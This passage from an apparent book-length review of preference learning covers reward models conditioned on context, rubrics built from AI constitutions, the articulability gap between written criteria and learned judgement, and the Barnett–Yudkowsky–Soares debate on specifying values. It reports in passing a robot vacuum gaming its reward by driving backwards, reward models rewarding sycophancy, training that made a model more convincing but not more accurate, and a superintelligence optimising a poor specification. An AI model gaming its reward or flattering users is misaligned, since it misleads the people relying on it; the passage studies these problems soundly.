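The model that is wrong about the context is exactly right about what the family would want on each kind of evening, so its first sum is zero. Its whole error comes from the second sum, which is 2 × 0.2 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.2. Under the Bradley–Terry model, it predicts that a judge would prefer leaving the jigsaw 80% of the time, when the true figure is 55%. More comparisons of clips labelled "guests" or "no guests" wouldn't help, because it already predicts those correctly.

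The formula gives only an upper limit on the error. If leaving the jigsaw were better by 2 points every evening, a wrong estimate of how often guests come would do no harm, though the second sum would still be 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8. But being right on average is often not enough. If guests are coming tonight, the true gap is −4, so even the correct model's average gap of 0.2 favours the wrong action. The robot therefore has to find out whether to expect guests.

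Pitis and colleagues see this as a reason to ask people for the context as well as more choices. Asking for it would also let developers decide how to combine the contexts, instead of getting a Borda count by default. But the approach works only if reward models use the context they receive.

To test this, Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo create over 20,000 examples in which a change of context reverses the preference. One prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One answer discusses nutrition and history, and the other discusses the food industry. A student in a nutrition class should get the first, while a student preparing for a business competition should get the second. Without the context, a model can only guess, and all the models they tested scored about 50%. The context was either a short criterion, such as "considers the economic impact", or a description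 of the user's situation:

| | Correct with a criterion | Correct with a situation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reward model (Mistral, 7 billion parameters) | 86.7% | 74.9% |
| The same model, trained on this kind of data | 98.5% | 96.2% |
| Llama 3 Instruct, 70 billion parameters | 92.5% | 81.1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 90.1% | 74.8% |
| People, on 100 examples | 97% | 95% |

The gains are large, but every model except the specially trained one did clearly worse when given a situation than when given a criterion. Whoever writes a criterion has already worked out what the situation calls for, which is often the difficult part. Training closed most of the gap on these examples. On another research group's data, where the context was a system prompt (standing instructions to a chatbot), the same training raised accuracy from 67.9% to 78.7%.

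Models also sometimes ignored the context. Pitis and colleagues took ordinary comparisons and added an instruction to rate *bad* answers higher, so a model that followed it should have disagreed with the original choices most of the time. The standard Mistral reward model still agreed with 65% of the choices in one dataset, and a small version of Llama 3 agreed with 87% in another. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with 39% and 31%, respectively. Few users want bad answers, but the test shows that a reward model can be told the context clearly and still score answers much as it did before. These models are from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

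Someone also has to supply the context. For 1,000 real Chatbot Arena votes, GPT-4 guessed a context from the prompt and the two answers, which raised the trained model's accuracy only from 77.2% to 78.1%. When GPT-4 could also see which answer the user had chosen, accuracy reached 90.9%. That figure is inflated, because a context written with that knowledge can give away the answer. Still, the small gain when GPT-4 couldn't see the choice suggests that finding the context is now harder than using it.

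A person's earlier choices are a more promising source of context. Pitis and colleagues wrote profiles of five imaginary users, then had GPT-4 Turbo choose between answers as each user would and infer each profile from some of those choices. On average, the trained model predicted 53% of a user's choices without a profile, 64% with a profile inferred from two choices, 70% from eight, and 76% from 32. With the real profile, it predicted 80%. They conclude that 16 to 32 choices capture most of a profile's benefit.

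This is far fewer than the tens of thousands of comparisons in ordinary RLHF. However, the same language model made the choices and interpreted them, and real people are likely to be less consistent than a character described in one paragraph. One user also fell short of the average, with 32 choices raising accuracy only from 53% to 61%. And a profile describes what is stable about a person, so it might include that the parent hates mess, but not that her guests arrive at eight.

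### Learning when a feature matters

To keep a newspaper away from a hot stove, the robot has to learn that distance to the stove matters only when the stove is hot. In *Context Matters*, Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025) point out that when the owner turns the stove on, her preference for safety stays the same, but the distance now affects safety. They therefore have the robot learn *calibrated features*, which are features adjusted to the context before the reward function uses them.

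For example, suppose closeness to the stove and heat both run from 0 to 1, and the calibrated feature is their product. For a newspaper at closeness 0.8, the feature is 0 when the stove is cold and 0.8 when it is at full heat. A cautious family's objective might subtract 10 points per unit of the feature, and a hurried family's might subtract 3. At full heat, the penalty is then 8 points for the cautious family and 2.4 for the hurried one, and when the stove is cold there is no penalty for either. The robot has to learn the effect of heat only once, and then one number for each family.

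A person teaches the robot a single feature, such as distance from the stove, by looking at two situations and picking the one that better respects that feature. They can also answer that there is no difference, which shows the robot when the feature doesn't matter. The robot has to work out which parts of the situation determine the answer. In the simulated tests, a situation consisted of 23 numbers describing the position of a robot arm, the objects around it, and two circumstances, such as how hot the stove is and how full a cup is.

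After this preparation, the robot matched methods that learn the effects of context indirectly, using a tenth as many ordinary comparisons. With 5 to 10 comparisons, it was up to 15% more accurate than those methods. In those tests, though, the researchers had told it which feature depended on context, so it could use all 100 preparatory questions on that feature. Its advantage was smaller when all three features depended on context.

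Twelve people also taught the robot how far to keep a utensil from a person and from a stove. They thought the robot captured their preferences better after 25 questions than at the start, and better still after 50. Only six shared a general view of how a utensil's sharpness should affect its distance from a person. The other six described five variations, so a single factory setting would not suit everyone.

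When heat could take any value, the robot failed to learn that a completely cold stove doesn't matter, which was the example that motivated the method. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues attribute this to randomly chosen questions, which rarely covered such cases. They didn't see the problem in the study with people, which used a few fixed levels.

Another approach is to ask people which features affected their choice. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024), people compare two mushrooms and say which features mattered, such as colour. The method treats any feature they don't mention as irrelevant, so it creates extra comparisons by swapping those features between the mushrooms and keeping the person's choice the same. This produced accurate rewards from fewer comparisons, without making the task significantly harder for people.

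That assumption is reasonable for mushrooms but risky for context, because people often don't mention what they take for granted. Suppose the robot burns the newspaper and breaks up the jigsaw in one clip, and does neither in the other. The parent picks the second clip and mentions only the fire. The method would then create a comparison in which she prefers a broken jigsaw and an unburnt newspaper to an intact jigsaw and a burnt newspaper. She might well agree with that choice, but after enough such examples the robot would learn that she doesn't care about jigsaws.

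### Asking about what the teaching left out

People can't attend to everything at once, even when demonstrating a task. Someone who shows a robot how to carry coffee might carefully avoid the laptop but pay little attention to how close the mug gets to another person. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) uses an earlier method to detect such neglect from the demonstrations. The method sorts features into those the person taught well, those they neglected, and those irrelevant to the task, such as the distance to an apple.

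Based on this sorting, the robot keeps its estimates for the features the person taught well, discards those for the neglected ones, and assumes the irrelevant ones are worth about zero. Then it looks for the comparison whose answer would reduce its uncertainty the most. Nearly all the remaining uncertainty is about the neglected features, so it asks about those. It can also tell the person what it is unsure of, so they know what to look at.

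In simulation, the robot's learned rewards scored 13.0% higher after five questions than with standard questioning, and 11.3% higher after ten. The largest difference was 30.8%, after four questions. In a study with 12 people, the new starting point and the explanations each significantly improved what the robot learned, and using both worked better still. People found questions with explanations easier to answer, though they didn't significantly prefer them overall. One participant liked balancing the features herself, and another wasn't sure how much weight to give the feature the robot had mentioned.

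Their uncertainty matches a problem in the simulations. When the person had neglected only one feature, explanations helped at first and then made the results worse. Answers about only the distance to a person don't show how to weigh that distance against the laptop's safety. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the questions as the robot learns, but haven't yet worked out how.

The study also gave the robot the correct sorting, whereas a robot in a home would have to rely on its own. A language model helps decide which features are irrelevant. If the model classed a jigsaw as irrelevant to clearing a table, the robot would give the jigsaw a value of about zero and ask about something else.

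### Adapting to a new person

A model could adapt to a new user on the spot by reading a few of their past choices instead of questioning them at length. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, study a model that receives these choices as part of its input and predicts the next one. They prove that, for some new users, the predictions remain wrong even with unlimited examples.

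How often people choose an option doesn't grow in proportion to how strongly they prefer it. Suppose one person prefers A to B by 1 point and another prefers it by 4. If we count each choice of A as +1 and each choice of B as −1, their average choices under the Bradley–Terry model are 0.46 and 0.96. The model that Sun and colleagues analyse can only estimate a preference by multiplying this average by a fixed number. Multiplying by 2.16 gives the right answer for the first person, but about 2.1 instead of 4 for the second.

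Sun and colleagues describe this as a fundamental limit of binary choices, but their proof covers only a simplified single-layer model, which can't use all the information the choices contain. Skalse and colleagues proved that unlimited comparisons are enough to determine how strong a preference is, as long as people make mistakes in the way the Bradley–Terry model assumes. A more flexible learner might therefore recover that strength.

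They propose recording how long people take to decide, which Xing also suggested as a way to detect inattention. In a standard model of decision-making, stronger preferences lead to faster choices, and the average choice divided by the average time is proportional to the strength of the preference. In the example, this ratio is 2 for the first person and 8 for the second, so a fixed multiplier works for both.

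In a simulation with new kinds of users, adding response times raised accuracy from 78.3% to 89.1% for the simplified model and from 69.4% to 87.5% for GPT-2, a small language model. Adding them slightly lowered accuracy for familiar kinds of users. The researchers also used data from 42 people choosing between pairs of snacks. Given 16 example choices from people unlike those in training, GPT-2 correctly predicted 70.5% of further choices with response times and 63.1% without them. The benefit is moderate, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that response times may be hard to measure outside a laboratory.

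In the snack study, every participant had already rated every snack from −10 to 10, and the model used those ratings as its features. It only had to learn how each person combined them.

### When nobody has listed the feature

Suppose somebody has pencilled a plumber's phone number in the margin of the newspaper on the kitchen table. The robot that asks targeted questions has a list of features, such as distance to the stove and to people, but the phone number isn't on it. The robot could be certain about every feature on the list and throw the newspaper away without asking. Calibrated features wouldn't help either, because writing on the newspaper wouldn't change the robot's description of the scene.

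Inverse reward design depends less on such a list. In its harder tests, the robot avoided lava without having a feature for it, because lava produced unfamiliar sensor readings. A robot that had never seen handwriting on a newspaper might be cautious for the same reason. But if its vision system outputs only the label "newspaper", the robot gets no information about the handwriting and can't recognize it as unfamiliar. A robot that was cautious about every unfamiliar mark would also leave much of the table uncleared.

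All these methods therefore share the weakness, but it is more serious in some than in others. A designer doesn't always have to know which circumstances will matter, since the robot with calibrated features picked out heat and fullness from 23 numbers. But the machine's input must include those circumstances in a form that distinguishes them. Stating the context in ordinary language avoids the need for a fixed list, because a sentence can mention a phone number as easily as a stove. Somebody still has to think of writing that sentence, though, and some of what people rely on may be hard to put into words.

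Language models can make the list of features longer. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues and Merker and colleagues both point to work in which a language model proposes the features from a description of the task. This is probably the most practical improvement, since a language model can suggest hundreds of things that might matter on a kitchen table. But the robot then has to discard most of them before it asks anything, and it won't ask about the ones it discards wrongly.

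A robot may also be able to detect that its list is incomplete. Merker and colleagues describe earlier methods in which a robot checks how well the reward functions it can represent explain a person's behaviour, and flags behaviour that none of them explains well. If the parent keeps putting the newspaper back on the table, and neither the stove nor the guests explain it, the robot has evidence that something is missing from its list. That evidence wouldn't identify the missing item, so the robot would have to ask her an open question instead of offering two clips.

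## How much of human judgement can be put into words?

A parent can tell the robot in one sentence that guests are coming at eight. She would find it much harder to explain what makes a table look welcoming, though she recognises it at once. Researchers developed RLHF for goals like this, which people can recognise more easily than they can describe.

### Tacit knowledge

The philosopher Michael Polanyi called this kind of knowledge *tacit* and wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, most people can pick out a friend in a crowd but couldn't describe the friend's face well enough for a stranger to do the same.

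The sociologist Harry Collins distinguishes *somatic* tacit knowledge, which comes from having a body, from *collective* tacit knowledge, which comes from belonging to a group. A cyclist needs somatic knowledge to balance and collective knowledge to predict when a driver will give way, which varies from city to city. A household robot would need somatic knowledge to grip a wet glass and collective knowledge to lay a table that guests find welcoming. Collective tacit knowledge is close to what Dreyfus meant by a background of practices.

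Collective knowledge is particularly hard to write down because the group keeps changing it. Collins and Martin Kusch give the example of love letters, which would soon stop seeming genuine if everyone followed the same recipe.

Even a detailed written code leaves a lot to the reader's judgement. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang et al., 2026) cites research on food-safety inspectors who applied the same code to identical conditions and disagreed 60% of the time. Reviewing one another's work reduced the disagreement, but adding rules did not.

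### Written criteria as objectives

Developers rely more and more on written criteria. In *constitutional AI*, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model uses a list of principles to criticise and revise its own answers and to choose between pairs of answers. These choices replace many of the human comparisons in RLHF.

A *rubric* is a more specific list of criteria. A judge, usually another language model, scores an answer on each criterion, and the objective function takes a weighted sum of the scores. A rubric for the kitchen table might give 4 points for removing the plates, 10 for keeping the jigsaw intact and 2 for wiping the surface. A robot that did everything except wipe the surface would get 14 out of 16.

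In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) turned Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models into a rubric of 329 criteria. Each criterion covers a single behaviour, such as overstating certainty. Feedback that is too harsh and feedback that is too soft are separate criteria, so a higher score always means more of the behaviour. To weight the criteria, the researchers had language models rank sample answers according to the constitution, then found the weights that best reproduced those rankings. They used only 89 of the criteria, mainly because many of the others describe behaviour that rarely arose in their experiments.

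The main advantage of a rubric is that developers can see what they are rewarding and change one part of it. When Gaebler and colleagues gave more weight to conservative arguments and less to liberal ones, three models gave more conservative answers, even on political topics absent from the training data. Some criteria were harder to separate. Rewarding models more for fulfilling requests made them more helpful but also more harmful.

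A judge can't assess some criteria from the answer alone. If a chatbot agrees with a user, for example, it may be flattering them or the user may be right. So the judge also sees how the chatbot answers when the user's opinion is removed from the prompt. This gives the judge some context that an ordinary comparison leaves out, but only because somebody realised that flattery was a risk.

### Rules and reasons

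OpenAI's public Model Spec sets out how its models should behave. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the Spec combines a few rules that no user can override with many defaults that users can change. The Spec also includes worked examples and lists of considerations for difficult cases. For instance, a model acting on a user's behalf should avoid irreversible actions and unpleasant surprises, while balancing this against finishing the job quickly. A robot that followed this advice would have a reason to slide the jigsaw onto a board instead of breaking it up.

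OpenAI trains and tests its models against the Model Spec, but the document is not an objective function. OpenAI wrote it mainly for people and left out the training methods. The company compares it to a written constitution, which cannot anticipate every case and needs later rulings to interpret it.

Anthropic relies more on explanation. The constitution it published in January 2026 contains a few absolute prohibitions but mostly describes what the company wants and why. Anthropic argues that a model that understands the reasons will handle unforeseen situations better. OpenAI uses the same idea in a more limited way. Its document opens with the company's general aims. The models are not meant to pursue these aims on their own, but the aims should help them when it is unclear how a rule applies.

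Suppose the parent tells the robot never to touch the jigsaw, and then a glass of water tips over beside it. A robot that knows only the rule will let the pieces get soaked. If the parent has also explained that her daughter is still working on the jigsaw, the robot can infer that it should lift it out of the way. The reason conveys part of the rule's purpose, so it covers a case the parent never considered.

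This argument is persuasive, but the tests that accompany these documents don't settle it. OpenAI has published evaluations based on the Model Spec and reports that newer models comply with it better. These evaluations don't compare models that learned the reasons with models that learned only the rules. Gaebler and colleagues don't make this comparison either, because they converted the whole constitution into scoring criteria.

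Developers can drop some rules as models improve. OpenAI used to tell its models to show their work before answering questions that needed calculation, but says newer ones learn to do this through reinforcement learning. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), an August update removed guidance for models that predate this kind of reasoning. Other rules will probably last longer because they deal with questions on which people disagree, or make up for a model rarely knowing a user's full situation. Even so, OpenAI does not expect explicit rules ever to cover everything that matters about a model's behaviour.

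### 317 million judgements

Spangher and colleagues tried to measure how much written criteria leave out. They collected 2.8 million texts from coding, mathematics, law and policy, academic research, journalism, fiction and humour, along with 317 million judgements of those texts. People had made these judgements for their own purposes, for example by accepting a paper for a conference, putting an article on a news site's homepage or voting for a joke. The researchers used this data to create 42 tasks in which a model must predict which texts people favoured.

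The 317 million judgements are less varied than they sound. About 219 million are reactions to tweets from news outlets. Only 16 million are individually recorded decisions, reviews or votes, and the rest come from totals such as the number of likes.

The researchers compared three ways of predicting the judgements. The first used only programs, such as one that checks whether a change to some software makes it fail a test it used to pass. The second added written criteria, such as whether every step in a proof is justified. A language model scored each text on these criteria, and another model learned how to combine the scores. For the third, they trained a language model with 8 billion parameters directly on the texts and the judgements. It could also use the criteria, and it could learn what else made a text good without being told.

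They scored each method by how often it ranks a text that people favoured above one that they didn't, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The *articulated share* is how much of the trained model's advantage over chance the programs and written criteria can match:

articulated share = (score with criteria − 0.5) / (score of trained model − 0.5)

For votes on short stories, the criteria scored 0.665 and the trained model 0.792. Measured from a baseline of 0.5, the articulated share is 0.165/0.292, or 57%. Spangher and colleagues call the remaining 43% the *articulability gap*.

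| What the models predict | Programs | Programs and written criteria | Trained model | Articulated share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readers' votes on short stories | 0.609 | 0.665 | 0.792 | 57% |
| Citations of academic papers | 0.695 | 0.724 | 0.888 | 58% |
| Whether project maintainers accept a code change | 0.550 | 0.638 | 0.692 | 72% |
| Readers' votes on jokes | 0.634 | 0.721 | 0.760 | 85% |
| Whether an agency responds to a comment on a proposed rule | 0.711 | 0.791 | 0.832 | 88% |
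| Which answer to a maths question the asker accepts | 0.591 | 0.632 | 0.644 | 92% |

Spangher and colleagues compared 19 tasks by field. The articulated share averaged about 61% in both peer review and creative writing, 85% in humour, 86% in coding and in comments on proposed regulations, 88% in mathematics, and 89% in press releases. In humour, a list of criteria that included misdirection and how widely a joke was likely to spread predicted votes nearly as well as the trained model did, although the researchers had expected humour to be one of the hardest fields to put into words.

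These results support learning from judgements. On most tasks, a fairly small model learned something about people's preferences that a long list of written criteria missed. The gap also appeared in coding and mathematics, where developers often rely on automatic checks. Programs that checked whether mathematical answers were correct barely predicted which answers people accepted, perhaps because people also want an answer they can follow.

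The percentages measure how much of this trained model's predictive ability the criteria capture, not how much of human judgement people can put into words. For example, the trained model scored 0.777 at predicting whether a conference would accept a paper, while the recommendations of half the paper's reviewers scored 0.881. So the reviewers knew or noticed things that neither the criteria nor the trained model captured. A more accurate model would lower the percentages even if people could put just as much into words.

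### Criteria that nobody had found

A gap could just mean that the researchers had missed some good criteria. They used four automatic methods to propose more, and drew on a collection of 53,413 criteria that people had written in professional guides, community rules and similar sources. To estimate what they still hadn't found, they borrowed *capture–recapture* from ecology. If most of the animals in a biologist's latest catch belong to species she has never seen before, there are probably many more species to find. For criteria, the estimate is:

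value of undiscovered criteria ≤ G × μ / (1 − μ)

G is the improvement in score from the latest round of searching, and μ is the chance that the next proposed criterion will be new. If the latest round added 0.006 and 40% of its proposals were new, the undiscovered criteria should add at most 0.006 × 0.4/0.6 = 0.004. This assumes that searches tend to find the most useful criteria first. A rare but very valuable criterion could add more than this limit, so the researchers also calculated how valuable it would have to be to close the gap. To test the estimate, they cut earlier searches short and found that later gains stayed within the limit at all 30 points they checked.

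For votes on stories, the search seems to have found nearly all the useful criteria it could. The score rose from 0.607 with 8 criteria to 0.665 with 144, and appeared to be levelling off at 0.668, far below the trained model's 0.792. Better instructions for the judge, or a better judge, also made too little difference to close the gap.

The evidence is weaker for other tasks. Only ten have this estimate. For citations, undiscovered criteria might add more than 0.05, so the gap of 0.164 could shrink considerably. In a Twitter joke contest, they might add 0.101, which is more than the gap of 0.029.

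The search was also automatic, and no expert wrote a rubric for the study. Spangher and colleagues acknowledge that someone who knows a field well might include things their methods missed. Their results are therefore better evidence about the rubrics developers can generate with little effort than about the best rubrics people could write.

### Clues that have nothing to do with quality

The trained model might also have an unfair advantage. On a question-and-answer site, the first answer may get more votes because more people see it. A model that detects which answer came first can predict the votes without learning what makes an answer good.

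Spangher and colleagues searched for such clues by, for example, scrambling the words of a text to see whether a model could still predict its success. They also asked a language model which of the features they had found were irrelevant to quality. They then deleted the clues from the texts, compared only texts with similar clues, or adjusted the models' scores to remove the clues' effect.

The strictest test removed from the trained model's score everything that a simple formula could predict from a list of suspect clues. The trained model then stayed ahead of the written criteria in only 3 of 13 tasks. It was clearly ahead on stories (0.737 against 0.668) and citations (0.773 against 0.724), and barely ahead on a task about regulations. On paper acceptance, it dropped from 0.777 to 0.654, slightly below the criteria's 0.668.

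They describe this test as deliberately harsh. A longer story may also be a better one, so removing the effect of length removes some real quality too. This is a fair defence, but it means the other ten tasks don't give clear evidence either way. The votes on stories are the most convincing case, because the trained model's lead remained after both this test and the search for more criteria.

The suspect clues for academic papers include unidiomatic English and fashionable technical terms. Reviewers may well be influenced by both, in which case a model that learns to use them is predicting human judgement correctly. Whether it should learn them depends on whether the reviewers would defend that influence if someone pointed it out, which statistics can't show.

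### Crowds and experts

The gaps tended to be smallest when experts picked a few winners and largest when crowds voted. In academic research, the articulated share was 64% for papers that conferences selected for special attention, 61% for acceptance and 58% for citations. A list of the year's best very short stories showed no gap, but the trained model may have had too little to learn from, since only 1,568 stories were available and no method predicted the choices well.

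Spangher and colleagues also found that tasks with more judges per decision tended to have larger gaps. The rank correlation across 28 tasks was 0.46, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the two measures rank the tasks identically. Collins's account would predict this if large groups share norms that nobody has written down.

However, the correlation only weakly supports Collins. When crowds vote, the number of votes also determines whether a text counts as successful, so it isn't an independent measure of how many people were involved. According to the paper's appendix, the correlation mostly restates the difference between crowds and smaller groups of judges.

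Other differences between the tasks might explain the pattern just as well. Among six crowd-based tasks, longer texts had larger gaps. The gap averaged 30% when people judged a whole composition, such as a story or paper, and 13% when they judged a response to a particular question or need. The researchers noticed this last difference only after seeing the results, so it needs testing on new data.

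### Choosing by the criteria

A gap in prediction matters more if it changes which text a machine would choose. Spangher and colleagues took groups of competing texts, such as answers to the same question, and had both models pick a winner from each. When the models picked different papers in the citation task, people had favoured the trained model's choice 4.4 times as often as the other model's. The ratio was 2.1 to 1 for paper acceptance, 1.5 to 1 for stories and 1.4 to 1 for accepted answers in mathematics. The trained model chose better in 13 of 16 tasks.

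A smaller gap didn't always mean that choosing by the criteria did less harm. In mathematics, the gap was smaller for accepted answers than for votes, but the harm was greater. When the best answers are close, missing a minor quality can change which one is chosen.

The researchers then studied how a machine chooses among texts written by other machines. They had three families of language models respond to the same prompts under six instructions, and added some human stories. On average, the text the trained model ranked highest came about 70% of the way up the ranking based on written criteria. The text ranked highest by the written criteria came only about 60% of the way up the trained model's ranking. A random choice would average about 50%.

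Spangher and colleagues conclude that selecting for qualities people can put into words loses some of the qualities they can't, while selecting for the unstated qualities loses much less of the stated ones. They compare this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it. They explain that the trained model can detect most of what the criteria reward, but the criteria don't measure the qualities they leave out.

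One prompt was for a story about a necromancer. The criteria favoured a scene between a master and an apprentice that was half dialogue, with rising tension and a strong ending. The trained model favoured a first-person account with no dialogue and a distinctive voice. Across 7,236 generated stories, the criteria tended to favour dialogue, escalation and payoff, while the trained model favoured rhythm, subtext and ambiguity. A system trained on the criteria might well write stories that follow the advice in writing guides but feel lifeless.

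This result is suggestive, but much less certain than the results on human texts. Nobody asked people which of the generated stories they preferred, so the trained model may have been wrong about them. The difference between 70% and 60% is also modest, and in the necromancer example each model ranked the other's top story around tenth out of 22. The researchers only ranked finished texts and left training a system on either model for later work.

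### Is the gap tacit knowledge?

Spangher and colleagues ruled out several other explanations for the gap, but they say they haven't shown that it is tacit knowledge as a person would hold it, or separated somatic from collective tacit knowledge.

To find out what the criteria had missed, they asked two people to compare texts with large and small gaps. The two often mentioned clear writing, a twist or a new idea. So people can name at least some of what the criteria miss, even if they can't describe it precisely enough for a language model to score it reliably.

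Some of the gap may come from missing context. A judge can't tell whether a paper is original without knowing what else has been published. To test this, the researchers gave the model that used written criteria information about how similar papers had done. This closed 46% of the gap for citations without adding new criteria. The same kind of information closed only 12% of the gap for stories and none of it for jokes, so familiarity with a field doesn't explain the whole gap.

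Votes and citations measure popularity as well as quality. A paper may be widely cited because its topic became fashionable, and a story may get votes because it appeared when many people were online. The researchers adjusted for topic, publication and year, but the criteria that predict citations agreed only moderately with those that predict which papers conferences select for special attention. The citation gap was three times as large for papers about ten years old, whose reputations had had the most time to change for reasons unrelated to the text.

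This objection applies most strongly to the study with the best evidence for the gap, because that study relies on votes on stories, which measure popularity. The trained model may have learned what makes a story good, what wins votes on one website, or some of both. The study shows that learning from judgements can capture a pattern people haven't stated, but it doesn't show that they would want a machine to pursue that pattern.

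The work is also a new preprint. The researchers trained the main model only once for each task, and some tasks have small test sets. Other groups will need to repeat the comparison with rubrics written by experts and with judgements that depend less on popularity.

It is also unclear how far the results apply to RLHF. Spangher and colleagues suspect that people who know they are being observed tend to give judgements they can justify. A contractor who compares two answers under written instructions may therefore reveal less tacit knowledge than an editor choosing tomorrow's front page.

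### What a rubric keeps out

Losing what people can't state is sometimes an advantage, because judgements contain prejudices as well as taste. Gaebler and colleagues trained reward models on preferences they knew were biased by gender. Ordinary reward models largely reproduced the bias, while models limited to the criteria in a rubric reproduced much less of it, because the rubric had no criterion through which most of the bias could enter.

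They also found that their fitted weights rewarded sycophancy. Because sycophancy was a separate criterion, they could see this and penalise it instead. Models trained with the corrected weights were much less influenced by users' opinions, even on new topics. An ordinary reward model might have the same fault, but nobody could find it by reading its weights.

A developer who uses a rubric therefore loses the unstated part of human judgement, both good and bad, that training directly on judgements would keep. A developer can combine the two methods, for example by training on judgements and adding a penalty for sycophancy, but this only helps with faults that somebody has already thought of. The parent can't say whether she would stand by the rest of her unstated judgement until she sees what the robot does with it.

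Spangher and colleagues recommend measuring the gap before choosing a method. Written instructions and rubrics are probably enough when the gap is small. If it is large, they suggest learning from the decisions people make in their ordinary work, and leaving the judgement to people if that fails too.

How much a rubric leaves out also depends on what its reader already knows. One of the best criteria for predicting votes on jokes was how likely a joke was to spread. The written criterion was only a few words long, and few people could explain how to judge it, but the language model scored jokes on it well enough to be useful, probably because it had read a great many jokes and people's reactions to them.

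## Do language models already understand the context, and is that enough?

Language models learned to judge jokes from text that also describes many jigsaws, dinner guests and hot stoves, and how people react when someone handles them badly. Perhaps feedback only has to get a model to use what it has already learned, rather than teach it most of the context behind a goal.

In December 2022, it was still reasonable to doubt that machines knew the context behind human goals, as the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell did in her Quanta Magazine column *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?* She recalls an old computer with a DWIM ("Do What I Mean") command. If she typed something that produced an error, she could enter DWIM and the computer would often work out what she had meant. Machines that learn from rewards have tended to do worse. One programmer rewarded his robot vacuum cleaner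 for speed and penalised it when its front bumper hit the furniture, so it drove backwards.

Mitchell was replying to the writer Brian Christian, who thought the methods used to teach a robot to do backflips might also teach "helpfulness" or "kindness". She objected that ethical concepts depend much more on context. For example, people want an AI assistant to be truthful, but they may also want it to withhold information to protect someone's privacy, feelings or safety. Many such exceptions are hard to put into words. She concluded that machines must grasp humanlike concepts before they can learn ethical ones, and called this AI's most important open problem.

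OpenAI released GPT-4 three months later. Language models can now discuss when a truthful answer would be cruel, and can usually suggest a tactful one, even though nobody listed the exceptions for them. This considerably weakens Mitchell's argument as a claim about what machines can represent. It doesn't show that language models have concepts in her sense, since a model could handle familiar cases well and strange ones badly.

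Mitchell also doubted that anyone could insert goals into an intelligent machine. She thought its goals would have to develop through its own social and cultural upbringing, as people's do. Language models fit this description better than the machines she was criticising, because they absorb a great deal of human culture before developers train them on any reward. But a model can learn what a culture values without being trained to pursue it.

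### A value function that anyone can ask

In 2023, the researcher Matthew Barnett argued that GPT-4 should make Yudkowsky and his colleagues more optimistic. He distinguished understanding human values from *specifying* them, which means providing an explicit function that gives the value of any outcome. A machine that merely understood human values might lie about them or say nothing, leaving people unable to use its knowledge. With GPT-4, a user could describe an outcome, ask whether it was good, and get an answer nearly as sensible as an average person's. Barnett expected models that handle both images and text to provide an adequate value function soon. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values.

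Barnett's argument relied partly on *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, the essay that introduced the Outcome Pump. If a program can get a person's judgements from a language model, nobody has to write the long description of them that Yudkowsky thought a safe wish would need. Barnett also cited a 2017 talk by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who told the story in which Mickey Mouse tells an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares considered this fairly realistic for fictional AI, but Barnett didn't expect near-future systems to fail so badly at tasks like this.

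Yudkowsky replied that he had never doubted that a superintelligence could predict what people would approve of. He said the hard part was getting anything into a machine's *preferences*, and that the complexity of human values made this harder because more had to get through an unreliable process. He compared better prediction to smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which would be useful if the machine could be built but would do little to make it possible. In a note he added to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* in May 2024, he wrote that the essay is about how much a designer would have to get into a superintelligence's preferences, not what the superintelligence could predict, and that its example isn't about an AI.

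Barnett answered that he had never confused the two, and that his post had explicitly said so. He was talking about specification, which he considered separate from both understanding values and caring about them. *The Value Learning Problem* gives some support to his reading of the earlier arguments. In it, Soares warns that a superintelligent machine would act as programmed, but that the "fit between human intentions and formal specification could be poor". This warning is about specification, but it is also consistent with Yudkowsky's reply, because a machine might understand the intention perfectly and still follow the poor specification.

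Soares raised a more important objection in his reply, arguing that answering ethical questions as well as a person does not identify anything safe to optimise. It is easy to say that someone should call an ambulance if a woman is in labour and the car has a flat tyre. But a powerful system would search through outcomes that nobody has considered, and small errors in its model of human judgement could lead to very different futures. He also doubted that ordinary people could provide a suitable function directly. He thought designers would do better to point the machine towards what people would conclude after careful thought, and that most of the difficulty lay in pointing a machine at any goal at all.

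Barnett replied that if people could do this indirectly, a model that judged nearly as well as they did should nearly be able to do it too. He asked for an example of moral reflection that people could do but models would still be unable to do by, say, 2028. Soares suggested training a model only on text from before 1990 and asking it what superintelligent machines should do. He didn't expect it to propose relying on people's considered judgement in this indirect way, though he admitted that this test was only loosely related to the ability they were discussing.

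Another critic pointed out that a program could also phone a random person and ask what is good, which wouldn't solve the problem. Others replied that a stranger would know nothing about the decision and would answer slowly, while a language model can receive the whole situation at once. This reply is good when the model's input includes the relevant circumstances. But a household robot could describe every object on the kitchen table to a language model, and the description still wouldn't include what the daughter told her mother about the jigsaw that morning.

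Barnett's claim is convincing for the ordinary outcomes people ask chatbots about. A language model will say no if asked whether an explosion is a good way to get someone's mother out of a burning building. Soares's objection is about a different use of the same judgement, in which a system searches for whatever the model scores highest. Good answers to people's questions are only weak evidence that the model's judgement is reliable when used that way.

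### Predicting, scoring and acting

The two sides were partly talking about different abilities, each of which needs its own test:

| Ability | How to test it | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting what people would say about an outcome | Compare the model's verdicts with people's | Whether the verdicts stay accurate when a system searches for high scores |
| Providing a function that a system can optimise | Train a system on the model's scores and have well-informed people judge the results | Whether a more powerful system would find errors in the scores |
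| Acting on the knowledge | Give the model a task with an unstated requirement and see what it does | Whether it would do the same when its training rewarded something else |

GPT-4's answers to ethical questions and the success of Spangher and colleagues' trained model at predicting votes on stories are evidence of the first ability. Wen and colleagues' experiment is evidence about the second, because training on predicted approval made a model more convincing but hardly more accurate. Several recent experiments test the third ability by giving models incomplete instructions.

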